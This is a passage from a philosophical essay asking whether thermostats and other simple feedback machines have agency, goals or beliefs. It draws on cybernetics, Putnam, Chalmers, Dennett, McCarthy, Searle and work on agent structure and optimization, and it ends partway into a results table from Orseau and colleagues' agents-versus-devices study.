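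Of the five parts, the toy thermostat has input and output channels, and a boundary if one decides where to put the sensor. It lacks the others as ordinarily understood. Its stored bit reflects past readings but does not represent what the heater does to the room. Its table contains no set point, and it doesn't compare possible actions. The argument for the five parts does not show that the thermostat needs them, because the thermostat only has to work in rooms that a heater can warm. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), by researchers from the group, gives a similar example. In a maze without loops, a device that always follows the left wall will reach the exit, so its success is no evidence that it has a model or a plan.

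To make the conjecture precise, the researchers propose running every policy in a varied class of environments, discarding the policies that perform badly, and asking how much agent structure the rest must have. Lookup tables are a problem for this approach because a table can match any successful policy for a limited time. One solution is to limit the length of a policy's description, which would exclude the five-billion-row thermostat and keep the six-entry one. Another is to add environments until the table encounters histories for which it has no row. The researchers hope for a theorem that would give a minimum degree of agent structure based on a policy's performance, running time and description length. They acknowledge that they have not yet defined most of the terms, and that some policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure.

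Winter Cross, a Dovetail research fellow, sought a more limited result in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, the subject of a talk scheduled for February 2026. Cross models policies as finite automata and notes that for every finite environment, some finite lookup table performs arbitrarily close to the best possible strategy, so good performance alone isn't evidence of structure. Cross therefore looks at robustness, meaning how a policy's performance changes as the environment grows. A table has a fixed number of rows, so a policy that keeps improving as the environment grows must have some structure that the table lacks.

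A machine can have some structure and still fall far short of Dovetail's five parts. The toy thermostat returns to states it has been in before, so it can keep its room near 20 degrees indefinitely, which no finite list of histories can do. Its structure is a loop between two states, and it does no planning. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) derives a predictive internal state from stronger assumptions about performance on structured families of prediction tasks.

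Some possible counterexamples don't involve tables. A commenter on John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), which popularised the problem, suggested a virus, which might steer a whole population into coughing without planning anything. The commenter also mentioned a nuclear bomb, which reliably scatters distant objects, but doubted that it counts, because objects can be scattered in so many ways that the bomb hardly steers them towards a particular result. One could defend the conjecture against the virus by arguing that something with agent structure must have built it. That defence works for a thermostat, because its designer planned its table, but for a virus that evolved naturally, natural selection would have to count as the planner.

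### Does a stone run the thermostat's table?

If agency depends on internal structure, there must be a fact about which structure a physical object has. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that there is no useful fact of this kind for finite automata, because every ordinary open system (one that its surroundings can affect) realises every finite automaton.

By this argument, a stone in the sun can be matched to the toy thermostat's cycle of ON, ON, OFF, OFF. Outside influences keep changing the stone, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Over four minutes it passes through four different states, s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. If we define "ON" as being in s₁ or s₂ and "OFF" as being in s₃ or s₄, the stone goes through ON, ON, OFF, OFF, and the laws of physics take it from each state to the next. The same method can match the stone to any other sequence of states.

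This version ignores inputs and outputs. Putnam accepted that a system must have the right inputs and outputs to realise an automaton with inputs and outputs, but argued that any system that has the right ones can be counted as having any internal states one likes. If he is right, a theory that defines minds by their internal states adds nothing to one that defines them by behaviour.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an automaton's table also covers what would happen in situations that never arise. The toy thermostat's table holds for every combination of state and reading. In the second step of the cycle, the thermostat is in state ON and gets the reading "hot", so it switches to OFF. If somebody had opened a window and the reading had been "middle", it would have stayed ON. The stone would have moved on to some later state whatever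 the room's temperature, and Putnam's definition gives no reason to expect that state to count as ON, because the definition is fitted after the fact to one sequence of events.

Chalmers then showed that this requirement is still too weak. A system with a reliable clock and a dial that holds its setting can satisfy the requirement for any automaton without inputs. If the system also records its inputs and produces the right outputs, it can satisfy the requirement for automata with inputs too.

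The five-billion-row thermostat shows why a record of inputs is enough. Its internal state is the history of readings so far. Each history belongs to one of two groups, depending on whether it would leave the toy thermostat in ON or OFF. A hot reading then always takes the device from the ON group to the OFF group, and the other five entries of the small table also hold. Until it runs out of rows, the large table meets the requirement for implementing the two-state machine, even for readings that never occur.

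To exclude such cases, Chalmers proposed describing complex systems as *combinatorial-state automata*. The state of such an automaton has several components. Each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the automaton specifies. A stone is very unlikely to meet this condition for any complicated automaton. The stricter condition makes little difference to the toy thermostat, because its state has only one component. Chalmers's reply gives a reason to say that the thermostat runs its table and the stone does not, but running a table is not obviously enough for agency.

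### Does an agent need two levels of law?

Two recent papers argue that agency requires more than the structure of an ordinary state machine. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) want to explain how an agent can start an act itself, whereas a purely mechanical event only passes on earlier causes. They object to the common practice of modelling an agent and its environment as two Moore machines, because nothing in the mathematics distinguishes one from the other.

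There are three arguments that Moore machines are insufficient. First, they have only one level, so they cannot represent every physical system if some systems have a higher level with its own dynamics. Second, a model that does not match reality may lead to false conclusions. Third, analysing how information is structured does not by itself reveal what causes what. The second and third arguments apply to many kinds of model, so the case against Moore machines depends mainly on the first.

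The higher level they have in mind is a coarse-grained one, such as the overall activity of a large group of neurons. Let x be the state of the parts and let X = b(x) be the coarse-grained state, which cannot change unless x does. Any law in which X affects the parts can then be rewritten with b(x) in place of X, so X does no causal work of its own. Ohmura and colleagues avoid this result by adding a sequence c that selects an equation for the system to satisfy. One example is XY = YX, which requires two operations to give the same result in either order. Feedback changes the parts so as to reduce the error in the equation, while a separate law changes c. With some variables left out, the two laws are

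x′ = p(x, ε(c)) and c′ = P(c, w),

where a prime marks the next value, ε(c) is the error in the selected equation, and w stands for other variables that affect c. Ohmura and colleagues identify the law P with the "I" that initiates an act.

This system may not go beyond Moore machines. The definition of a Moore machine allows any set of states, so one can combine x, c and the remaining variables into a single state, and the two laws into a single update function. The argument may still show that the combined description hides an important division, but that is a weaker claim than that Moore machines cannot represent the system.

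The two laws also seem easy to satisfy. A heating controller with a built-in timer would apparently satisfy them if it kept the hall as warm as the kitchen by day and as warm as the bedroom by night. The timer selects the equation, feedback reduces the error, and the temperatures have no effect on the timer. Few people would call the timer the controller's "I". An ordinary programmable thermostat would not qualify, because the paper rules out targets on an absolute scale such as degrees, which depend on social convention. Ohmura and colleagues say it is not yet fully clear how a system could determine meaningful goals internally.

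### Must the rule itself change?

Kagan and colleagues propose a condition that one can test by measurement. They divide systems into three classes according to how they process information:

- A Class I system passes its input through, perhaps scaled and with some noise, so that one could work out the input from the output.
- A Class II system transforms its input in a way that loses information and may depend on the past, but the rule for doing so is fixed.
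- A Class III system also changes its rule in response to its own outputs. If Tₜ is the rule at time t and Rₜ is the output, the next rule is Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ).

They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to this class is not enough to make something one.

One study compared three simulated devices: a "thermostatic switch"; an ideal memristor, which is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage previously applied to it; and a "memristive bioreceptor", a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity and baseline. In plots of output against a regularly varying input, the switch showed no memory. The memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, which means that the same input produced different outputs depending on what had come before. The bioreceptor traced a loop that gradually shifted.

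The researchers ran two further tests for changes in the rule. In the first, they swept the input from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. The memristor's sensitivity settled at a constant value, while the bioreceptor's rose clearly after about 30 to 40 seconds. In the second, the input flipped abruptly between two values. The switch responded without delay and the memristor's delay was small and constant, but the bioreceptor's delay kept growing.

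These results separate the three simulated devices, but they have little bearing on thermostats. The simulated switch turned on and off on a fixed schedule, whatever its input, whereas a thermostat switches in response to temperature. A real on-off thermostat also probably does not belong in Class I, where Kagan and colleagues put it, because it loses information. If the heater is on, one can infer that the room was cold but not how cold. Kagan and colleagues also list applying a threshold among the operations of Class II systems. The toy thermostat fits Class II better in any case, because its heater setting at 20 degrees depends on its stored bit. Plotting the heater's setting against the temperature would give the kind of loop that Kagan and colleagues treat as a sign of memory.

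The toy thermostat fails their condition for agency whichever of these classes it belongs to, because its table never changes. But whether a change counts as a change of rule or a change of state depends on the description, as with Floridi and Sanders's guideline of adaptability. Suppose a modified toy thermostat has two tables, the usual one and one that treats "middle" as "hot", and swaps them every time the heater turns off. If we describe it as having two states, it changes its rule in response to its own output and belongs in Class III. If we describe it as having four states, one for each combination of heater setting and table, it follows a single fixed rule and belongs in Class II.

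This is awkward for Kagan and colleagues, who reject the view that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, on the grounds that it would make agency a property of the perspective rather than of the system. They could reply that the bioreceptor adjusts its sensitivity much more slowly than its internal state changes, and that this difference in speed is a physical fact. But the difference is a matter of degree, so someone would still have to decide how slow a change must be to count as a change of rule. They also don't apply this test of speed to thermostats, since they place even a thermostat that adjusts its own threshold in Class I.

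## Does correcting errors by feedback amount to having a goal?

The toy thermostat never changes its table, but it uses the table to correct errors in the room's temperature. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that some machines that correct their own errors are purposeful in the same sense as animals. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that could predict where an enemy plane would be when an anti-aircraft shell reached it.

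### Active, purposeful, feedback-governed, predictive

Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behaviour by what goes into an object and what comes out, ignoring how the object works inside. They count as behaviour any change in an object relative to its surroundings that someone could detect from outside, and then narrow this down in four steps:

- Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown ball is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. So is a soaring bird, because the energy it controls stays in the air around it.
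- Active behaviour is *purposeful* if someone may interpret it as directed at a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.
- Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if signals from the goal correct it along the way. This is negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the output.
- Teleological behaviour is *predictive* if the object responds to where its target is going to be.

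Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reject the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock serves its maker's purpose, but its movement leads to no particular final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. They argue that a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because reaching the target is intrinsic to how it performs.

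"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives a snake striking at a frog as an example of purposeful behaviour without feedback. The strike is probably over before nerve impulses could travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles, so the frog's movements cannot alter it once it has begun. Another of the paper's examples is a machine that somebody sets to hit a light, although it cannot detect light. These examples are hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, on the grounds that some signals must come from the goal at some time. The snake at least saw the frog before it struck, but only the person who aimed the machine received any signal from the light.

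Among systems with feedback, an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Rosenblueth and colleagues call the cat's behaviour first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

The paper does not discuss thermostats, but the toy thermostat seems to belong in the same class as the amoeba because it makes no predictions. It keeps heating until the room has reached 21 degrees.

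Feedback can also prevent a machine from reaching its goal. If a light-seeking machine overshoots badly whenever it turns, its swings grow and it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. From this they suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison is good evidence that the same analysis can describe how animals and machines go wrong, but in making it they assumed that the machine had a purpose.

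### Taylor's objections

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" was a vague way to define purpose. They defended the concept by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink selects the purpose of bringing the glass to the mouth, and the right muscles then contract without further instructions. Stimulating the motor regions of the brain produces movement without triggering any purpose. They concluded that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and doesn't depend on interpretation. But their argument is about people, and it doesn't identify the corresponding fact about a torpedo.

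The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 definitions one by one in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He observed that a perfectly static object "behaves" under the 1943 definition if the things around it are moving. He also noted that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things are related in some way. On that reading, a clock that runs down at midnight has reached a correlation with midnight, and it is hard to see why this is not its goal. According to Tugby's *Teleology* (2024), Taylor also gave the example of a pendulum, which returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind.

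Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the 1943 paper. Tugby cites several of their points. An observer can test a hypothesis about a system's goal by putting the system in different situations and seeing whether it adjusts. The behaviour that reveals a goal comes in degrees. A machine's goal can also differ from its designer's, as when a weapon persistently hunts targets that nobody meant it to attack. They were even willing to count a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as purposeful.

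In his rejoinder, Taylor noted that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what their purposes are. He proposed that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for some future state and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. A thermostat would then have a purpose only if it had beliefs and desires, which raises the question of whether such states are more than an observer's attribution. Taylor's account may describe human purposes well, but it doesn't rule out a simpler kind. His rejoinder also included an objection that does not depend on this account.

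### Searching for something that is not there

A torpedo may hunt for a ship that has already left the area. The 1943 account explains the torpedo's purpose by signals from its goal, but in this case no ship is there to send them. It still seems correct to say the torpedo is looking for a ship. After Taylor raised this kind of case, the philosopher Israel Scheffler developed it in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), and it became a standard objection to explaining goals by feedback.

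A theorist who accepts that a system can fail to reach its goal has to say what the goal was in such cases. Tugby gives the example of his baby son crying at night while his parents slept through it. The baby may have been crying for milk, play or a cuddle, and since he got none of them, we can't tell which from the outcome.

The thermostat can fail too, although it seems better placed than the torpedo because its goal is a temperature and its signals come from a room that is always there. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, the room is at 15, the heater is on, and an open window removes one extra degree per step. The heater then only cancels the loss, so the room stays at 15 and the heater never stops. A heater that somebody had left on would do the same, so it is unclear what makes 20 degrees the thermostat's goal.

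One answer appeals to what the system would do in other circumstances. Scheffler's later example is a dog shut in a cave, pawing at the door. Perhaps leaving is its goal because it would leave if the door opened. Tugby, developing an objection by the philosopher Lowell Nissen, imagines a deep freeze outside. If the door opened, the dog would feel the cold on its nose and decide to stay in, although its goal until then had been to get out. Adding "unless its goal changes" would fix the example, but the definition of a goal would then rely on the concept of a goal.

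This difficulty does not arise for the toy thermostat, because its table is fixed. If somebody closed the window, the room would warm to 21 degrees and the heater would switch off. The table, the wiring and the physics of the room make this true, and we can describe them all without mentioning goals. Appealing to what the machine would do therefore works better for a device this simple than for a dog, but it still leaves some doubt about what the goal is. If somebody packed ice around the sensor, the heater would keep running however hot the room got. We could say that the device was failing to keep the room at 20 degrees or that it was trying to keep its sensor at 20, and both descriptions fit everything it would do.

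Another answer is that the goal is whatever the system represents internally. Tugby discusses Frederick Adams's version, in which the position of a thermostat's dial can represent the target temperature. A torpedo could similarly store the sound of the ship it seeks, and would keep that stored sound even when the ship was absent.

A badly calibrated thermostat shows the limits of this solution. Suppose the dial is set to 20, but the sensor reads five degrees too low, so the device holds the room at 25. If its goal is 20, the goal depends on the numbers somebody printed on the dial, although Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted purpose to be intrinsic to the machine. If its goal is 25, the dial's position matters only because it affects what the device would do, so the internal set point adds nothing to the first answer. Rosenblueth and Wiener would presumably choose 25, given their example of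 the weapon. The toy thermostat has no dial, yet it holds its room near 20 as reliably as a thermostat with one.

Tugby himself objects that a thermostat is too simple to represent anything except metaphorically. Representing something that does not exist seems to require *intentionality*, the property of being about something, which many philosophers attribute only to minds. He adds that if intentionality itself involves having ends, it cannot help explain goals in purely mechanical terms.

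### A marble in a bowl

A marble at the bottom of a bowl also returns to its place after a push, and most people would not say it has a goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude it with a more exact definition. Suppose a system with parts A, B and C maintains some condition G, and a change in A would take it out of G if B and C stayed the same. The system is goal-directed if B and C instead change in a way that keeps it in G or brings it back.

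The thermostat meets this definition because a fall in the room's temperature makes the heater turn on, which warms the room again. The marble also meets it if we treat its position and the force on it as parts of the system. A push changes the position, the force changes with it, and the marble rolls back.

Nagel therefore added a condition drawn from Gerd Sommerhoff's 1950 work. The states of the parts must be independent, so that the state of one at a given moment does not determine the state of another. Nagel's example is Watt's governor. When it is not connected to the engine, the laws of nature allow any engine speed to occur with any spread of the governor's arms. The marble fails the test because its position on the slope determines the force that returns it.

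The toy thermostat passes the test while still connected, because the heater can be either on or off when the room is at 20 degrees. In Wooldridge's memoryless thermostat, the reading determines the heater's setting, so that device passes only if we first break the connection, as Nagel does with the governor.

Nagel's condition is too easy to meet if we may disconnect a system's parts to test whether they can vary independently. A wooden block attached to a wall by a spring returns to its place when somebody pulls it and lets go. While the two are attached, the block's position fixes the spring's length, just as a steadily running engine fixes the spread of its governor's arms. If we unhook the spring, its length no longer depends on the block's position. The block and spring therefore meet Nagel's condition just as the governor does, but they have no better claim to a goal than the marble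 does.

Tugby describes a second way to exclude the marble, which is to require a negative feedback mechanism. He thinks it clear that pendulums and balls in bowls are not such mechanisms. Ashby's theorists would have disagreed, because they counted any circular causation as feedback. The mathematics is on their side. Near the bottom of the bowl, with friction, the marble approximately obeys

acceleration = −kx − cv,

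where x is its distance from the bottom, v is its velocity, and k and c are positive constants. A motor that pushes an object back towards a set position, with a force that depends on the error and the speed, can produce exactly the same equation. An observer who saw only the motion could not tell whether it came from a bowl or from a motor.

The source of the energy is a better way to tell the marble from the heater. The marble rolls back with energy from the push, so its behaviour is passive by the first step of the 1943 classification. A heater warms the room with energy from fuel or the electricity supply, not from the draught that cooled the room. This test also excludes the block and spring. But Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have given up this distinction when they accepted the weighted roulette wheel, which someone spins by hand and which tends to settle with its heavy side down,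 much as a marble settles in a bowl. Tugby suggests that one could accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree.

### Small targets and large basins

The AI alignment researcher Alex Flint also treats the difference as one of degree. In *The ground of optimization*, he defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a large set of possible configurations, its "basin of attraction", into a much smaller target set. It must still do so after something disturbs it. One example is a computer program that approaches the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If somebody overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still reaches the same answer.

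Many stable things do not qualify. A satellite given a small push goes into a different orbit and does not tend to return. A cap keeps water inside a bottle, but the target set is the same as the starting set, and a molecule placed outside would not go back in.

The toy thermostat and its room qualify easily. Temperatures from 10 to 30 degrees and two heater states give 42 possible starting configurations. Four of them make up the usual cycle, and the other 38 lead into it, so the room recovers from a passing draught.

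A ball in a valley also counts as an optimizing system. *Defining optimization* calls this kind of case "boring optimization" and notes that most definitions would include it, although people are usually interested in optimization because it is unusual or impressive. Flint accepts the ball as a weak example. If a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom is added, it can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. Flint considers the system with the robot a stronger optimizing system because it recovers from a wider range of disturbances.

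He compares systems in three respects, and each helps to separate the thermostat from the marble:

- *Robustness* is the range of disturbances a system can absorb. The thermostat copes with changes in the room but not with all changes to itself. If one entry of its table kept the heater on after a hot reading, the room would warm without limit.
- *Duality* is how clearly the system divides into a part that does the optimizing and a part that undergoes it. One can separate the thermostat from the room, but a marble and a bowl have no such division of labour.
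- *Retargetability* is how easily a tiny change can give the system a different target. Recalibrating the toy thermostat's sensor is enough to move its cycle, whereas somebody would have to reshape the bowl to make the marble settle elsewhere.

The thermostat's advantage in retargetability does not depend on Nagel's disputed step of disconnecting the parts. This advantage also explains why people naturally speak of the thermostat's target, since a small adjustment to one component changes the room's final temperature. Even so, *The ground of optimization* does not treat every optimizing system as an agent. A tree grows towards its full size and can sprout again after being cut down, but Flint does not count it as a goal-directed agent. He also warns against assuming that some part of a system must be the optimizer, since a person needs a liver to earn money but the liver is not an optimizer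 of income.

### A feed-forward rule in a loop

In *Feedback is central to agency*, Flint suggests that an agent is a kind of device that creates a feedback loop between the world and itself. He compares three ways to build a self-driving car. The first follows a fixed list of turns, which works only if nothing unexpected is on the road. The second applies simple rules to its sensor readings, such as moving left when another vehicle is too close on the right. The third searches for a plan by simulating what would happen under each alternative. Flint calls the second kind of system "adaptive" and gives the thermostat as his example.

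The thermostat's own rule is feed-forward, since it takes a reading and outputs a heater setting. There is feedback only because the heater warms the same room the sensor measures, a connection the thermostat website lacks.

The connection also determines whether the feedback corrects errors or makes them worse. Suppose an electrician wires the toy thermostat to an air conditioner, so that the room cools by one degree per step in state ON and warms by one degree in state OFF. A cold reading then turns the cooling on, and a hot reading turns it off. The room moves further from 20 degrees, although the table and the sensor are unchanged. So if the thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20, it has that goal only as part of a particular arrangement. This is hard to reconcile with the 1943 paper's description of some machines as "intrinsically purposeful", unless the machine includes whatever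 makes the feedback correct errors.

### Are people the unusual case?

All these arguments test simple machines against a concept of purpose that people first apply to themselves. In *Why people are atypical agents* (2002), the philosopher Don Ross argues that philosophers should stop treating mentally competent adults as the standard example of an agent. Given work in the behavioural sciences, he thinks we could apply the concept of an agent more consistently by starting from simple goal-directed systems governed by feedback, such as insects. People would then be agents "by extension", in the same sense as countries or corporations.

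If Ross is right, the thermostat's inability to deliberate is no longer a reason to deny that it is an agent, because only unusual agents deliberate. But his examples are insects, which do much more than hold one variable steady. They also keep themselves alive, which matters to those who ground goals in self-maintenance, as Barandiaran and Rama do in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. Ross's proposal also depends on what the concept of agency is used for. A biologist comparing the behaviour of many species may want a prototype that covers most of them, while a court deciding who is responsible for a fire has good reason to use people as the prototype.

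### The doorstop, the thermostat and the governor

The doorstop has no goal by this criterion. It counts as behaving only in the sense that Taylor ridiculed, because the door moves and the doorstop does not. The energy it pushes back with comes from the door, and if somebody kicks it across the floor, it does nothing to return.

A thermostat has a goal in the limited sense that it corrects departures from a set temperature, provided that we count the heater and its power supply as part of it. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) would classify the switch alone as passive, like a soaring bird, because it controls energy that remains outside it. Even with the heater and power supply included, the thermostat's goal is only as definite as its effects, which do not settle whether it is regulating the temperature of the room or of its own sensor.

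The same applies to the governor, with the engine and boiler in place of the heater. On its own, the governor is passive, because the engine's rotation lifts its weights and moves the linkage to the valve. Together with the engine, it uses the steam's energy to correct the engine's speed. Nothing in it needs to represent the right speed to do this. The weights, the linkage and the load on the engine together determine the speed at which the engine settles, and an engineer can change the target by adjusting the linkage.

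## When does talk of wants and beliefs describe a machine better than its mechanism does?

On Taylor's account of purpose, a thermostat has a purpose only if it has beliefs and desires. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued that people may properly ascribe both to it. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he says that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine.

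McCarthy's thermostat works like the toy one, switching when the room is a degree too cold or too warm. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He says it has no opinion about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. These beliefs match the toy thermostat's three sensor readings better than they match its memory, which is a single bit recording whether the heater is on.

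McCarthy proposed criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs, because he did not think one formula could pick out the beliefs of every machine from its internal states. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, change in reasonable ways as observations come in, and make the machine's behaviour look roughly rational given its goals. If two sets explain the behaviour equally well, the smaller is better, so a stone that never changes is ascribed no beliefs. Complexity alone does not make a machine a good candidate for beliefs. McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, although they are more complex than thermostats.

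McCarthy conceded that nobody needs to talk about beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly as a provocation. Talk of beliefs is more clearly useful for a large computer program. Even someone who has the complete program may be unable to observe its present state, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly to be useful. It may then be quicker to find a fault by asking which of the program's beliefs is false.

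McCarthy had used this method on his own heating. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. It turned out that a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but a valve was stuck, and neither thermostat had a false belief. Talking about beliefs let him distinguish the possible faults without referring to how the thermostats measured temperature. He also noted that many kinds of thermostat have the same beliefs but different mechanisms.

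### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle attacked McCarthy's claim in 1980, in the paper that introduced the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He also openly asserted, without arguing for it, that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false.

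Searle thought that real beliefs have content that can be true or false, and that people hold them strongly or weakly, anxiously or dogmatically. If a thermostat had beliefs, he thought, then telephones, adding machines and livers might have them too, and a theory of the mind could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from everything else.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had only ever ascribed beliefs to systems for which doing so is the best way to express what somebody knows. For example, an adult might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child learns something true without learning any engineering. McCarthy compared the thermostat's beliefs to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count sets with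 at most one member, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

This answers the objection that beliefs would be everywhere. It does less to show that the word "belief" means the same thing for a thermostat as for a person, which McCarthy's own test of legitimacy seems to require. A woman who believes that her room is too cold may put on a jumper, complain to her landlord or move to another room, whereas the toy thermostat's belief only turns on the heater.

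### Dennett's stances

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the idea of a system whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to it. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. The *design stance* assumes the thing will work as designed, so anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or chips. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expects it to do whatever would best serve those wants.

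On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and there is nothing more to having them. He saw that this might count everything as a believer. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern, and by the same reasoning the doorstop, because we chose the beliefs and desires to fit and they predict nothing we didn't already know.

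Saying that a thermostat "wants the room at 20 degrees" tells someone who has never seen inside one that it will turn the heater off when the room is warm. An engineer gains little from this description, because the mechanism is easy to follow. Dennett nevertheless rejects the conclusion that whether something has beliefs depends on how clever the observer is. People choose whether to treat a thing as having beliefs and wants, but how well doing so would predict its behavior is an objective fact.

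Daniel Dennett defends talk of wants and beliefs by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from physics. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact motions of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. But countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians did not see what these movements have in common, they would miss a real pattern. The argument is weaker for the toy thermostat, because its six entries already contain nearly every pattern in its behaviour.

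### What are a thermostat's beliefs about?

Dennett first grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but then says that even this is too generous, because the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. We can say only that it can believe that some A is too F or too G, and that it should do K if it wants A to be more F. With different attachments, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If we renamed the toy thermostat's readings "low", "middle" and "high" and connected its output to a pump, the same six entries would keep the water in a tank near a fixed level.

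Suppose we give the thermostat an eye that can recognise people shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. We also let it choose its boiler fuel, buy the fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. A general-purpose eye requires great complexity inside the machine, and with these added connections to the world, each internal state can follow from many others and help produce many more.

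Each addition to the thermostat reduces the number of other jobs it could do. It couldn't be expected to control the level of a water tank, for example, because shivering people and fuel prices have nothing to do with the water level. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, though Dennett says others are always possible in principle. At that point we say the machine has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. A thermostat's beliefs then differ from a person's in degree.

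Searle had considered a similar proposal, in which the computer sits inside a robot with a camera and limbs. He imagined himself in the computer's place, receiving symbols from the camera and sending symbols to the limbs without knowing where they came from or went. He would still understand nothing, so he thought adding a camera and limbs did not help. Although Dennett's argument does not show that the enriched thermostat understands anything in Searle's sense, it gives a reason why the simple thermostat's states are about so little. Searle denies that the simple thermostat has beliefs without giving such a reason.

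The philosopher Jonathan Bennett largely agreed with Dennett but wanted to exclude thermostats. His *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) proposes a "unity condition", under which talk of beliefs and wants is justified only if it unites episodes of behaviour that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so a trigger explains all of the behaviour. But if an animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, its actions may have nothing in common except that each tends to bring it food.

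The toy thermostat resembles the sea creature. A cold reading always leads to heating and a hot reading never does, so saying "it wants the room warmer" does not unify its behaviour any further. McCarthy's point that beliefs stay constant across different thermostats does not help, because Bennett's condition concerns the episodes in one system's behaviour. Dennett's enriched thermostat could meet the condition, since it might respond to shivering, a complaint or the date in any of several ways, all of which tend to warm the room. Bennett accepts that the condition is a matter of degree, but he thinks some things do not meet it at all.

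### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate which of two descriptions of a system is better, which neither Dennett nor Bennett does. It ignores the design stance and compares two ways of describing a system that receives an input and gives an output at each time step. A *device* description states the mapping from inputs to outputs directly. An *agent* description states a function that the system optimises, and derives the outputs by working out which actions would serve that function best.

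Let x be the sequence of inputs and y the sequence of outputs. There are many possible device descriptions, each with a prior weight, and each gives the observed outputs some probability. The weighted average of these probabilities is M_d(y | x). The corresponding average over agent descriptions is M_g(y | x). If an observer starts by thinking that the system is equally likely to be a device or an agent, Bayes' rule gives

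P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)).

A description scores higher when it gives a high probability to what the system did. A vague description gives that behaviour a lower probability because it spreads its probability over many other behaviours that it fits equally well.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A triangle moves up, down, left or right along a path that the experimenter chooses. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its own last move and to what is in the square ahead, which may be a wall, empty space or one of the balloons. These make 24 combinations, so there are 4²⁴ possible rules, or about 280 trillion. Described as an agent, the triangle has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. A standard planning method works out the best moves for each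 goal from every square. Both descriptions allow for some departures from the rule or from the best move.

The results are negative log likelihoods, the natural logarithms of the probabilities with the sign reversed, so a lower number means a better description. Numbers can be compared only within a row, because longer paths generally produce higher ones.

| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
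|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
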